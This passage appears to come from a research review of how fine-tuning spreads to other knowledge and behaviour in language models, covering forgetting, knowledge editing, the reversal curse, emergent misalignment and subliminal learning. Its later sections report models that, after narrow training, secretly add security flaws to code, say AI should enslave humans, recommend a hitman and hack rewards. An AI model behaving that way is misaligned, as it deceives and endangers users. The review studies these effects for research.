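Kaplan and colleagues then created two intermediate conditions by replacing one or two pieces of each name-like name with pieces of identifiers. Before fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's vectors for the invented names were to its vectors for real cities. The table shows the similarity at the last layer and the accuracy lost after training on 10,000 facts.

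| Invented names | Mean cosine similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

This is some of the best evidence for the memory view, because a measurement made before training put the four conditions in the right order. The loss in accuracy grew much faster than the similarity, but that isn't a serious problem, because an answer changes only when another answer has a higher logit. Accuracy therefore need not fall in proportion to the shift in the logits.

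The test compares averages over groups of names, though, and the groups may differ in other ways, such as how familiar their pieces are. A more direct test would check whether learning that Bergadena is in Greece damages the model's answer for Bergamo more than its answer for Tokyo, and whether the wrong answer it gives for Bergamo is Greece.

The choice of answers made little difference, since with a million name-like places the loss was between 38 and 41 points whether the countries were real, invented or random labels. This may be because Kaplan and colleagues spread the answers evenly over the countries. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) taught Llama 3.1 8B up to 3,000 new facts with rank-one adapters. When the training data favoured certain entities, the model tended to default to a few overrepresented answers. A linear memory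 would do the same, because errors that point in the same direction add up.

### A formula for forgetting

Kaplan and colleagues explain their results with a linear memory that stores each subject's key with the output vector of its answer. Suppose fine-tuning adds M new facts. The probability that the model forgets an old fact h is then approximately

Pr(forget h) ≈ g( m_h / (η √(S_h/d)) ), where S_h = Σⱼ ρⱼₕ²

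The symbols mean the following:

- **m_h** is the old fact's margin before fine-tuning, meaning the logit of its correct answer minus the highest competing logit.
- **η** is the learning rate.
- **ρⱼₕ** is the key overlap between new fact j and old fact h.
- **S_h** is the sum of the squared overlaps over all the new facts, or M times their mean square.
- **d** is the number of dimensions in the vectors.
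- **g** is a decreasing function whose exact form the theory does not determine.

The denominator is the typical size of the disturbance. Two random output vectors of length one have an inner product of about 1/√d, so each new fact raises or lowers a competing answer's score by roughly ηρ/√d. These random changes partly cancel, so the total disturbance grows with the square root of S_h. Forgetting becomes likely when the disturbance is large compared with the margin. The disturbance doubles if every overlap doubles, or if the model learns four times as many facts.

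The margin also seems to matter in practice. The Qwen model's accuracy fell by about 21 points on facts it had answered correctly under only some of the prompts, compared with 13 points on well-known facts in the same analysis.

Kaplan and colleagues use the formula only to rank cases by how much forgetting to expect. Its derivation uses a Gaussian approximation and assumes small training steps. It also assumes that every new fact has a different answer and that none shares the old fact's answer, but countries repeat throughout their data. The formula also holds the keys fixed, but in the experiments the middle-layer vectors for held-out places drifted by a cosine distance of about 0.11 when the model learned name-like places and 0.05 when it learned identifiers. Some of the forgetting may therefore come from changes in the keys.

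The formula gets even the ranking wrong when we use the measured similarities and compare runs of different sizes. A million identifiers with a similarity of 0.45 give an S_h of about 200,000, while 10,000 name-like places with a similarity of 0.71 give about 5,000. The formula therefore predicts more forgetting from the identifiers, but they caused a drop of at most 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the name-like places.

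One possible repair is to subtract the component that all the keys share. Because the answers were spread evenly over the countries, the errors written along that component would mostly cancel and do little damage. If every key in a condition were equally similar to the real cities, the correct order would return once the shared component contributed more than about 0.42 to each similarity, which is nearly all of the identifiers' similarity to real cities. A shared component that large is plausible, but it would make raw cosine similarity a poor guide to interference. A forecast would need to separate what a key shares with all the others from what it shares with particular ones.

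### Why self-distillation reduced forgetting

Kaplan and colleagues greatly reduced the damage with self-distillation. They trained the model on known facts for one pass and froze a copy as the "teacher". They then continued training the model on all the facts, with a penalty for the KL divergence between the teacher's predictions and its own. The table compares self-distillation with the best setting they found for each alternative.

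| Method | Accuracy on held-out facts | Accuracy on new facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.780 | 0.946 |
| Weight decay | 0.804 | 0.909 |
| Penalty for moving from earlier weights | 0.809 | 0.949 |
| The same, with important weights protected more | 0.826 | 0.948 |
| Low-rank adapter, rank 64 | 0.834 | 0.948 |
| Self-distillation | 0.908 | 0.934 |

Their explanation is that weight penalties don't account for overlap between keys. In a linear memory, the size of a write does not depend on the old fact's key, so shrinking every write equally gives no special protection to the facts most at risk. Nor does an adapter's low rank, because a random projection roughly preserves the overlap between keys. A penalty on predictions acts directly on the logits that interference disturbs. Although it uses only the training questions, it should also protect held-out facts with similar keys.

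A related experiment applied the penalty to only 76 tokens at each position. Choosing the teacher's most probable tokens reduced forgetting to about 3 points, whereas choosing random tokens left it at about 10, as in ordinary fine-tuning. The penalty seems to reduce forgetting by protecting the plausible competing answers.

Self-distillation may also help simply because it makes smaller writes. The penalty applies to questions about new facts too, and the teacher gave those answers very little probability. With Kaplan and colleagues' settings, the two parts of the loss balance when the new answer's probability is between 0.5 and 0.63. The model still gives the right answer, but training stops raising its probability much sooner. From a starting probability of 10⁻³, for example, reaching 0.999 requires twice the logit change that reaching 0.5 does. Ordinary fine-tuning with a target probability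 of about 0.6 would show how much of the benefit comes from these smaller writes.

### Predicting the effect of one edit on one fact

Knowledge editing allows a more direct test, because an experimenter can change one fact and measure the effect on another. In *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) did this for 1,000 pairs of facts in each of three models, using five editing methods. Before each edit, they took the hidden vector at the end of each subject's name, from the last layer that editing methods usually change. They then compared the cosine similarity of the two vectors with how much the second fact's logits, or the log-probability of its answer, changed.

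The rank correlations were between 0.70 and 0.92. Gradient similarity, which compares the two facts' gradients over the whole network, gave correlations between 0.31 and 0.69. The affected facts often had no obvious connection to the edited one. In GPT-J, for example, a fact about Kate Winslet's citizenship had a similarity above 0.7 with 1,257 others.

These correlations probably overstate how well the method would work on random pairs, because Baser and colleagues chose pairs that covered a wide range of effects. Another analysis in the same paper gives lower correlations for the change in Llama 3's logits, 0.62 to 0.71 instead of 0.80 to 0.88. But the method still clearly predicts the order of the effects much better than chance.

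Key overlap predicted the changes better than gradient similarity, one version of the whole-network view, but this was expected. The editors write at the end of a subject's name in a few chosen layers, which is also where key overlap is measured. Gradient similarity also covers all the other layers and ignores the length of the gradients. Ordinary fine-tuning writes at many positions in most layers, so gradient similarity might predict changes better there. The test also measures only the size of the change, not its direction, so it can't distinguish a useful inference from a new mistake.

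Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* that gradient similarity had a correlation of up to 0.85 with how well models updated answers that should change after an edit. But it had no significant correlation with the change in log-probability for answers that should stay the same. An earlier paper, *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, found that even a leading editing method severely affected 16.51 per cent of unrelated facts.

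### What a linear memory predicts for related questions

In the running example, the model initially gives "nine" 30 times the probability of "ten" for the shop's opening hour, a logit gap of 3.4. Suppose training continues until "ten" is 30 times as probable as "nine", which moves the gap by 6.8. The answer to a paraphrase of the training question should change too. In a linear memory, if the paraphrase starts with the same gap, that gap moves by 6.8 times the paraphrase's key overlap with the training question, so the answer changes if the overlap is above 0.5.

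If training continues until "ten" is 1,000 times as probable, the required overlap falls to 0.33. More training should therefore make the model answer "ten" to more distant phrasings, and also to the question about the library if that question's key is close enough.

Reversed questions are different. Learning that A is B adds the outer product vkᵀ to the matrix, where k is the key for A and v is the value for B. Presenting k returns v. To answer a question about B with A, the memory would have to return k when given v. But presenting v gives

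(vkᵀ)v = v(k·v)

which is v again, multiplied by an overlap. Multiplying by the transposed matrix, kvᵀ, would return k, but a transformer does not do this when it makes a prediction. The linear memory therefore predicts no reversal at all unless training also writes an entry in the other direction.

Two-step questions require two reads. If a model has learned that Sydney is in Australia, one read at the key for Sydney returns "Australia". To name the capital of Sydney's country, a later layer must use that result as a key for a second read. Training on the first fact doesn't ensure that the result arrives early enough or in the right form for the second read. If the two-step question overlaps strongly with the training question, the model may answer "Australia" instead of "Canberra".

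The following table gives these predictions for a single memory that has learned that A is B.

| Question | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| The same question in other words | B, if the keys overlap enough |
| The same question with "not" added | B, if "not" hardly changes the key |
| A question whose answer should be A | No increase for A, and possibly B again |
| A question about a property of B that mentions only A | B, unless a later layer does a second lookup |

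### Paraphrases, negations and reversed statements

Edits often carry over to paraphrases, which fits the first prediction, since the key at the end of a subject's name changes little with the wording around it. The negation results of Qin and colleagues do more to separate the possible explanations. After they edited models to say that Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of Syria, the models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". Across pairs of original and negated statements, the probability of the new answer rose almost equally for both, and their gradients were very similar. Key overlap and the tangent kernel can both explain this mistake, but an account in which the model learns the meaning of the new fact cannot.

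Gradient similarities were also mostly near zero where knowledge should have carried over between languages. When Qin and colleagues edited a fact in English or Chinese, a bilingual model often failed to give the new answer in the other language.

Berglund and colleagues found in 2023 that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A", which they called the "reversal curse". A linear memory predicts this failure. The tangent kernel is symmetric, but its symmetry is between two training examples. For errors of equal size, training on either example affects the other by the same amount. This doesn't imply that a model can retrieve the start of a statement from its end.

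Matelsky, Ungar and Kording (2024) found what at first looks like the opposite in *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning*. They fine-tuned Phi-3, a model with 3.8 billion weights, on single statements about invented things and measured how probable other statements became. A reversed statement gained about as much probability as the correct one. But the reversed statements were false, because they described relations that do not work in both directions, such as belonging to a category.

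The difference arises because Matelsky and colleagues averaged the log-probability over all the words in a statement, and a reversed statement contains the same words as the original. Fine-tuning writes at every position, so it can make those words more probable in any similar sentence without teaching the model to retrieve A from B. They describe the pattern as depending strongly on words and weakly on meaning. When they put the statements in the prompt instead of training on them, the model distinguished the two directions much better.

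### Questions that combine two facts

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) defines "ripple effects" as the changes that an edit should logically cause elsewhere. For example, if an edit gives Prince a new sibling, the model should also name Prince as that person's sibling, include the new sibling's profession when asked for the professions of Prince's siblings, and still name Prince's mother correctly. The paper's benchmark, RippleEdits, contains about 5,000 edits with questions of this kind.

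Three editing methods usually installed the edited fact in five models but did poorly on most of the tests. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked best. This fits the view that a write stores an answer but not its consequences. Later papers differ on which consequences are hardest. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) reports the worst performance on two-step questions, whereas *ChainEdit* (2025) describes logical implications, such as reversing a sibling relation, as the most challenging.

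Qin and colleagues also found the error expected from a single read. After the citizenship edit, models asked which language DiCaprio speaks often answered "Syria" instead of "Arabic". The gradient for the edited fact was much more similar to the gradient for answering the language question with "Syria" than to the gradient for answering it with "Arabic".

Ordinary fine-tuning has the same problem. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, taught new biomedical and academic facts to six Qwen and Llama models. For example, they taught the models that the gene IGFBP3 is expressed in embryos and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. They then asked which drug targets the genes expressed in embryos, which requires combining the two facts. The models recalled at least 97 per cent of the individual facts but answered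 only 5 to 18 per cent of these two-step questions correctly.

They did much better on questions about what two subjects have in common, such as which protein carries two particular drugs, answering 77 to 98 per cent correctly. A linear memory can explain the contrast. The question mentions both drugs, so it overlaps with both of their keys, and both entries return the same protein. One read adds the two results together, so no second lookup is necessary.

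To find out why two-step questions failed, Dai and colleagues copied the hidden vectors for the subject's name from one layer into another and let the model continue. With the best layers, this raised accuracy to between 18 and 54 per cent. In the three Qwen models, copying vectors from an unrelated fact instead gave only 15 to 19 per cent. The information was therefore already in the model, but ordinary processing did not use it. The best layers are known only after trying them all, so these results show what is possible, not what a practical method would achieve.

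Many of the best transfers moved a vector from a late layer back to a middle one. This makes sense if the first lookup finished too late for the second, because moving its result back makes it available to the second lookup. But transfers from early layers to middle layers also helped, which a late first lookup cannot explain. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) proposes more generally that, after an edit, a model's reasoning still follows paths connected to the old fact.

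Dai and colleagues also explain why continued training often doesn't help. Once the model recalls a fact, its error is small, so little gradient remains to make the fact useful elsewhere. They therefore added a loss that pulls the middle-layer vector for the subject towards its later-layer counterpart. This nearly doubled accuracy on two-step questions in two Qwen models and raised it by about a fifth in two Llama models, without reducing recall.

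Asking the Qwen models to reason step by step raised accuracy from 8–12 per cent to 13–39 per cent. Writing down the intermediate answer should make it available as a key for the next lookup. If the lack of that key were the only obstacle, models that recall nearly every individual fact should have done far better. Perhaps the questions they generate while reasoning produce different keys from the questions they trained on.

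### How a model can infer what it was not taught

Some inferences do succeed, and a single linear memory cannot explain all of them. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) studied cases in which people who live in Paris also speak French. The training data include both facts for some people but only the city for others, such as Raul. The model should infer that Raul speaks French.

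To explain how such an inference can arise, they analysed a one-layer attention model in which every name has an orthogonal key. Leaving aside what the question's wording contributes, the logit of answer a for subject s is

oₐ·wₛ

where oₐ comes from one trained matrix and wₛ from another. If Alice lives in Paris and speaks French, training moves o_Paris and o_French towards w_Alice, and so towards each other. When the model learns that Raul lives in Paris, w_Raul moves towards o_Paris. It therefore also moves towards o_French, and "French" becomes more probable for Raul.

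Huang and colleagues compared this with a model that multiplies the two matrices together and trains the product directly. The product has a separate entry for each subject-answer pair, so storing "Paris" for Raul does not favor French over any other language. This model therefore learned every training fact but failed to infer Raul's language. The two models can represent the same functions, but gradient descent finds a different solution in each.

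They also proved a lower bound on the inferred answer's lead over its competitors. For solutions that give every training answer a lead of at least 1, the inferred answer's lead is at least √(m_train/m_test) or 1, whichever is smaller. Here m_train is the number of people for whom the data include both facts, and m_test is the number for whom they include only one. With one complete example for every four incomplete ones, the lead is at least 0.5. The proof assumes fixed attention weights and describes the solution that long training approaches, so it does not cover short fine-tuning runs.

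The same mechanism produces false inferences. If Alice lives in Paris and writes code in Java, the model may conclude that Raul, who also lives in Paris, writes code in Java too. Huang and colleagues tested five language models with between 7 and 9 billion weights, giving both facts for a fifth of the people. They measured where the correct answer ranked among ten candidates, with 0 as first place. The average rank was between 0.00 and 0.13 for real pairs of cities and languages, and between 0.15 and 4.55 for arbitrary pairs.

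The evidence for false inferences is therefore less consistent. A model that recognized the five answers of the right type but guessed among them would have an average rank of 2. Some arbitrary pairings had average ranks close to 2 or worse, but others were clearly better, such as sports paired with music in OLMo (0.17).

This favours the whole-network view over key overlap. Raul's key is the same in both questions, so it cannot determine whether a fact about Paris should raise "French" or "Japanese". The other factor in the tangent kernel can distinguish them because it measures how similarly the two answers depend on the layer's output. A linear memory can make the French inference if the output vectors for "Paris" and "French" already overlap. To learn an arbitrary link between a city and a programming language, the model has to change how its answers relate to each other.

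### Do models store facts geometrically?

A rival account goes further and questions whether models use arbitrary keys at all. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, contrast two ways to store which items are linked. In an associative memory, the vectors Φ(u) and Φ(v) for two items are arbitrary, and a matrix W stores the links. In a geometric memory, the vectors themselves contain the links:

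associative score = Φ(u)ᵀWΦ(v)

geometric score = Φ(u)ᵀΦ(v)

The geometric score can reflect how many steps separate two items, even if they never appeared together during training. Comparing their positions can then answer a question that would otherwise need a long chain of lookups.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested this on graphs in which many separate paths lead out from one central point. Models learned every individual link, along with complete paths to some of the endpoints. The test asked for the path from the centre to a different endpoint. A model that stored the links as a lookup table would have to trace every step back from the endpoint to choose the right branch. The researchers argue that the time needed to learn this without guidance on the intermediate steps should grow exponentially with path length. Transformers nevertheless succeeded on very large graphs, and their vectors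 reflected the graph's overall structure.

This is strong evidence against treating keys as arbitrary addresses, at least in these models. It is weaker evidence against the memory view of fine-tuning, which requires only that a write spreads to overlapping keys. If pretraining places related items close together, this spread will produce some correct inferences as well as some damage. The geometric account also helps explain why editing one entity in a ring can distort the positions of many others.

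The experiments also differ from ordinary fine-tuning because the models learned a single graph from scratch and, on large graphs, needed every link in both directions to avoid the reversal curse. Dai and colleagues found failures on two-step questions, which suggests that fine-tuning rarely builds a similarly useful geometry for new facts. But fine-tuning does move the keys. In experiments by Kaplan and colleagues, the average cosine similarity between the model's vectors for new, name-like places and its vectors for held-out real places fell by about 0.09 as the model learned the new places.

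## Do these accounts predict broad changes in behaviour?

Most of the spillover described so far involves facts. Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also change how a model behaves on unrelated subjects. This is a harder test for all three accounts, because the new behaviour may look nothing like the training answers.

### Emergent misalignment

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which a user asks for help and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code in more than 80 per cent of new coding tasks. It also gave harmful answers to ordinary questions. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans and recommended a hitman to a user who complained about their husband.

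The researchers measured this emergent misalignment with eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do if it ruled the world. Another model scored each answer for alignment and coherence, so that nonsense would not count as misalignment. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time after fine-tuning and never before it. The rate was about 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

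Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did jailbreak training, which teaches a model to comply with harmful requests. In another control, the insecure code stayed the same but the user asked for it, and the broad misalignment disappeared. *Emergent Misalignment*, the team's original 2025 paper, describes a version in which the user needs the code for a computer security class.

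This last control changes only the request. The model still learns to produce the same insecure code, so learning to write such code can't be enough to make a model broadly harmful. Betley and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the assistant's apparent intent. Secretly adding a flaw to someone's program looks malicious, but giving a flawed program to a student who asked for one does not.

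Broad changes can be harmless. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned models on archaic names for birds. The models then sometimes answered unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century.

Few people expected emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues write that it surprised even researchers in the field, and a 2026 conference paper by Soligo and colleagues reports that surveyed experts failed to predict it.

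### What each account would have predicted

Someone who held the memory view could have predicted a broad change from the insecure-code data before training, because all the errors push towards insecure code, and the keys for code and for ordinary questions share a component. But they would have expected the model to write more code, since new mistakes should resemble the training answers. This partly happened when Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a base model (one without chat training), which then answered every question with code.

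The memory view would not have predicted a remark about enslaving humans. To explain it, we also have to assume that the vector a middle layer stores for insecure code makes later layers produce other harmful text. That is plausible, but it depends on the stored value and the rest of the network, so we can't infer it from key overlap.

The memory view better explains the security-class control. When the prompt asks for insecure code, the model should assign that code a higher probability, so the residuals and the writes should be smaller. But low probability can't be the whole explanation. A model trained to refuse harmful requests should assign a very low probability to answers that comply with them, yet jailbreak training did not cause the same broad misalignment.

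Under the whole-network view, an experimenter could have computed the tangent kernel between the training examples and a remark about enslaving humans. If the value was positive, and smaller for the security-class data, they could have predicted that fine-tuning would make the remark more likely and that the security-class data would have a weaker effect. But they would first have had to think of testing that remark.

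Broad changes are least surprising on the constant-shift view. A careless or malicious assistant is more likely than a helpful one to supply flawed code without warning, so a shift towards that kind of assistant lowers the loss on every example. If the user asks for flawed code, a helpful assistant would supply it too, so no such shift is needed. Similarly, a shift towards the nineteenth century makes every archaic bird name more probable. But other shifts also fit the data. The model could instead have become an incompetent programmer, or an ornithologist who uses old books.

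| Account | Is the change broad? | What does the model say? | Effect of the security-class request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Yes, if the keys share a component | More code | Smaller writes |
| Whole network | Depends on the measured kernel | Answers with a positive kernel | Depends on the measured kernel |
| Constant shift | Yes | Depends on which shift training finds | No harmful shift needed |

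Some of the later results favour key overlap over a shift that is equally strong everywhere. Misalignment increased when Betley and colleagues asked for answers as Python code or JSON. Asking for Python produced misaligned answers even from models that had seemed unaffected. They also trained GPT-4o on 14,927 number sequences from a model instructed to be evil, leaving the instruction out of the training data. Misalignment was strongest when they put the test questions in the same format as the training prompts. Training on sequences from a model instructed to be helpful, or given no instruction, caused almost no misalignment in any format, so the format alone was not responsible.

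The timing fits the memory view less well. If the error shared by the training examples spreads to all inputs, broad misalignment should appear along with the narrow skill. Versions of a Qwen coding model trained on secure and on insecure code differed in coding behaviour before step 40, but their answers to general questions diverged only after about that point. The general questions may have been a less sensitive test.

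Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the model's activations on a question before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. Fine-tuning also shifted the activations for training and test prompts in fairly similar directions. Both findings suggest that the pretrained model largely determines where misalignment appears, a claim all three accounts share.

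### Why the general solution wins

Different harmful datasets seem to cause much the same internal change. In 2025, Soligo and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on different datasets converged on a similar direction in their activations, and that removing this direction reduced misalignment. This raises the question of why training finds a general solution when a narrow one would also fit the data.

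Soligo, Turner and colleagues investigated this in *Narrow misalignment is hard, emergent misalignment is easy*, using 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. Ordinary fine-tuning produced a model that gave bad advice on about 60 per cent of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40 per cent of general ones. To limit the bad advice to medicine, they added a penalty for changing the model's predictions on similar questions about other subjects. This model gave bad medical advice up to 65 per cent of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. A narrow solution therefore exists, but ordinary fine-tuning did not produce it.

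They compared the two solutions in three ways:

1. **Efficiency** is the ability to reach a low loss with a small change to the weights. They multiplied each finished adapter by a range of factors and measured the training loss at each size. The narrow solutions usually needed a larger size to do their best, and even then their loss was higher.
2. **Stability** is resistance to disturbance. They replaced each set of adapter weights x by √(1 − ε²)x + εy, where y is random noise orthogonal to x, and increased ε. The loss rose faster for the narrow solutions.
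3. **Reversion** tests whether the narrow solution lasts. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the model became broadly misaligned again.

A linear memory with overlapping keys would rank the two solutions in the same order. Suppose every key has length one and a component of 0.8 along a direction m shared by all inputs. Medical keys also have a component of 0.4 along a direction d that only they share, and the rest of each key is unique. Two medical keys then overlap by 0.80, and a medical key overlaps with any other key by 0.64. Training should shift the output by one unit in the harmful direction e on every medical question.

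Plain gradient descent updates the matrix along the keys, and over many examples the parts unique to each key become negligible. The resulting matrix is e(0.8m + 0.4d)ᵀ/0.8. A narrow solution can use d alone, which gives the matrix edᵀ/0.4.

| Solution | Length of the weight change | Shift on medical questions | Shift on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 1.12 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Narrow | 2.50 | 1 | 0 |

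The narrow solution is less efficient than the general one because it needs a weight change more than twice as long. It is also less stable, because the noise in the test grows with the adapter's length while the useful shift stays the same. If we remove the penalty, new writes go along the whole keys again, and the solution drifts back towards the general one.

Both matrices in the example produce the same shift on medical questions, so the example doesn't yet explain why the narrow solutions had a higher loss even at their best size. But real medical questions won't all contain the same amount of d. If the amount varies between 0.2 and 0.6, the narrow solution shifts the output by 0.5 to 1.5, and the general one shifts it by 0.9 to 1.1. Cross-entropy penalizes a few large misses more than many small ones, so the narrow solution, with its less even shift, has a higher loss.

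One of the researchers gave a similar explanation when discussing the results. A narrow model has to recognize that a question is medical before giving bad advice, and it is heavily penalized whenever it fails to. *Flamingos among other things reduce emergent misalignment* tested this by giving the training prompts obvious hints that they belonged to a narrow domain. The models became less broadly misaligned but still gave bad answers within that domain. The memory view also predicts this, because a distinctive marker gives the training keys another feature that they share and other keys lack.

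However, shared keys in the trained layer can't be the full explanation. Soligo and colleagues also trained steering vectors, which have no keys, and again found that the narrow vector was less efficient and less stable than the general one. This difference must come from how later layers use the vectors. The whole-network view includes this effect, since the tangent kernel for a constant vector depends entirely on the later layers.

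Two further results fit the simple memory poorly. Training a rank-one adapter many times on only four examples could produce a narrowly misaligned model, although it gave bad advice much less often. In the toy memory, using four examples reduces the shift on other questions only from 0.8 to 0.75. Adding good advice on other subjects also worked less well than the memory view suggests, since repeated delta-rule writes on both kinds of example should eventually fit both. The model still became broadly misaligned when bad medical advice made up only a sixth of the data. The broad misalignment disappeared only at a dilution of about one to twelve, and by then the model gave bad medical advice less than 5 per cent of the time.

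### Tokens that every prompt shares

So far the shared component of the keys has been an assumption, but some keys are identical across prompts because of the chat template. Chat models receive each question inside a template, which often begins with a fixed system prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant". Prompts that begin with the same tokens have identical keys at those tokens, whatever the user asks next, just as questions that begin with the same subject's name do.

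Key overlap is most extreme at tokens that all prompts share, such as those of the chat template. Training can write at these positions even if the loss covers only the answer. A write at the system prompt in a medical conversation then takes full effect in a conversation about football with the same system prompt. *The Piggyback Hypothesis of Generalization* (June 2026) attributes the spread of narrow training to these shared tokens and tests a remedy.

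Small details of an experiment can also determine how broad the effect looks. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* points out that a fixed system prompt or formatting token in the training data can make the new behaviour depend on it. A test without that prompt or token would then underestimate what the model has learned. This complicates research on inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training and removes it afterwards.

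*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) changed the similarity between contexts directly. The researchers first trained a model to respond to ordinary web text the same way under a special prefix, such as one for a "Playful Mentor", as it would under its default prompt. They then taught it a new behaviour under that prefix. The first step made the behaviour spread more widely in all nine conditions. For reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), their measure of narrowness fell from 18.5 points to −0.1 under the Playful Mentor prefix and from 34.6 to 2.0 under a "Competitor" prefix. Because the researchers changed similarity before teaching the behaviour, this is better evidence than a correlation. But they measured similarity between responses, so we can't be sure that the keys became more alike.

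### Subliminal learning

The clearest evidence about shared tokens comes from subliminal learning, in which a trait passes from one model to another through data that seem unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues, who discovered the effect in 2025, told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They removed answers that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student, a copy of the same model without the instruction, also came to prefer that animal.

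In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained and tested student models under different system prompts. The default prompt for their Qwen model begins "You are Qwen", and another prompt they used begins "You are ChatGPT". The table shows how often students with rank-32 adapters named a wolf when asked about their favourite animal.

| Prompt during training | Tested as Qwen | Tested as ChatGPT |
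|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4% | 19.9% |
| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 95.7% |

They then switched the adapter on and off at individual tokens. Most of the effect remained when the adapter was active only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, and very little remained when it was active everywhere except that word. When they trained with an empty system prompt, the effect moved to the template's tokens, and it vanished when they left out the template. We would expect this if training writes at the tokens that number lists and animal questions have in common.

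#### How surprising are the numbers?

The average surprise of the teacher's data splits exactly into two parts:

average surprise = randomness of the teacher's choices + KL divergence between teacher and student

The first part can be large. A digit chosen at random from ten has a surprise of 2.3 nats, so a random three-digit number has 6.9 nats. That equals the surprise of a keyword with a probability of 10⁻³, the level at which priming became noticeable in the Outlandish experiments. But this part teaches the student nothing about the teacher, because it cancels when averaged over many samples. The student's average residual on each token is the teacher's probability minus the student's.

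Only the second part carries the trait, and it is probably small, because the two models differ by one instruction. This is consistent with earlier work by Schrodi and colleagues, who traced the effect to the few tokens where teacher and student make different predictions, and eliminated it by leaving those tokens out of the loss. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) repeatedly chose new training examples by the size of the gap under the current student. This produced a stronger preference than choosing at random in all six combinations of model and trait.

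Surprise therefore predicts this kind of spillover poorly, but the memory view can still explain how a small gap has a large effect. Over 10,000 writes at the same key, random errors of length 1 add up to a vector of length about 100, while errors of length 0.02 that all point the same way add up to one of length 200.

#### Why numbers can carry a preference

Shared tokens explain where the trait is stored, but not why errors on numbers create a preference for wolves. Training the final matrix on digits doesn't directly change the logit for "wolf", so the link must come from earlier layers, whose outputs affect the logits for both digits and "wolf".

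Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) analysed this link with the tangent kernel in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*. They used a small handwritten-digit classifier with ten outputs for the digits and some extra outputs that the teacher's training ignores. The student starts from the teacher's initial weights and trains only to match the teacher's extra outputs on random noise, yet it learns to recognize digits.

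Let J_z be the gradients of the digit outputs with respect to the weights that both sets of outputs share, and J_h the gradients of the extra outputs. In the simplest case, each model takes one small step:

1. The teacher's step changes the weights by −η_T J_zᵀg, where g is the gradient of its loss with respect to the digit outputs.
2. This changes the teacher's extra outputs by J_h times that amount.
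3. The student's step to match them changes its weights by η J_hᵀ times the difference in the extra outputs.
4. Multiplying by J_z gives the change in the student's digit outputs.

Altogether, the student's digit outputs change by

−η η_T M Mᵀ g, where M = J_z J_hᵀ

M is the tangent kernel between the digit outputs on an image and the extra outputs on noise. Because M is multiplied by its own transpose, the student's change can never point against the teacher's improvement, whatever M is. This depends on the teacher and student starting with the same weights. Otherwise the two kernels would differ, and the student's change could point in any direction.

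Li and colleagues' guarantee applies to a single step. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) measured longer runs. Students averaged 55 per cent accuracy on digits, where guessing would give about 10. The gradient for matching the extra outputs and the gradient for recognizing digits agreed in direction on 78 per cent of steps, but their average cosine similarity was only 0.0075, so the relationship between the tasks would be easy to miss in a few steps.

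The whole-network view is therefore the only one of the three that explains why numbers can carry an unrelated trait, but it doesn't yet explain the details in language models. The kernel argument assumes plain gradient descent, yet Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that plain gradient descent did not transfer the trait, even when it fitted the data about as well as Adam did. They found that a few adapter weights with very large gradients dominate the plain updates, while Adam's rescaling lets the small, consistent part of the gradient have an effect. Training all the weights also failed to transfer preferences in their three models, and Nief and colleagues found the same.

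#### A shift that predicts which traits transfer

Blank and colleagues explain subliminal learning as a constant shift in activations. They computed a steering vector for the trait by averaging the difference that the teacher's instruction makes to its activations. During training, the average change in the student's activations became closely aligned with this vector. Adding the student's own average change to the original model made it express the trait. Undoing the change along that direction in the student removed more than half of the effect.

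This explanation successfully forecast how strongly students would acquire preferences for 16 animals. The better the teacher's vector could steer the original model towards naming an animal, the more strongly students acquired that preference, with a correlation of 0.75 in Qwen. For the four animals where steering failed completely, the preference did not transfer. Steering worked for peacocks, and that preference transferred after ten passes through the data, though not after two.

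The forecast uses only the original model and the teacher's instruction, so an experimenter can make it before training the student. But the experimenter has to know which trait to look for, and someone who had only the number lists wouldn't know that.

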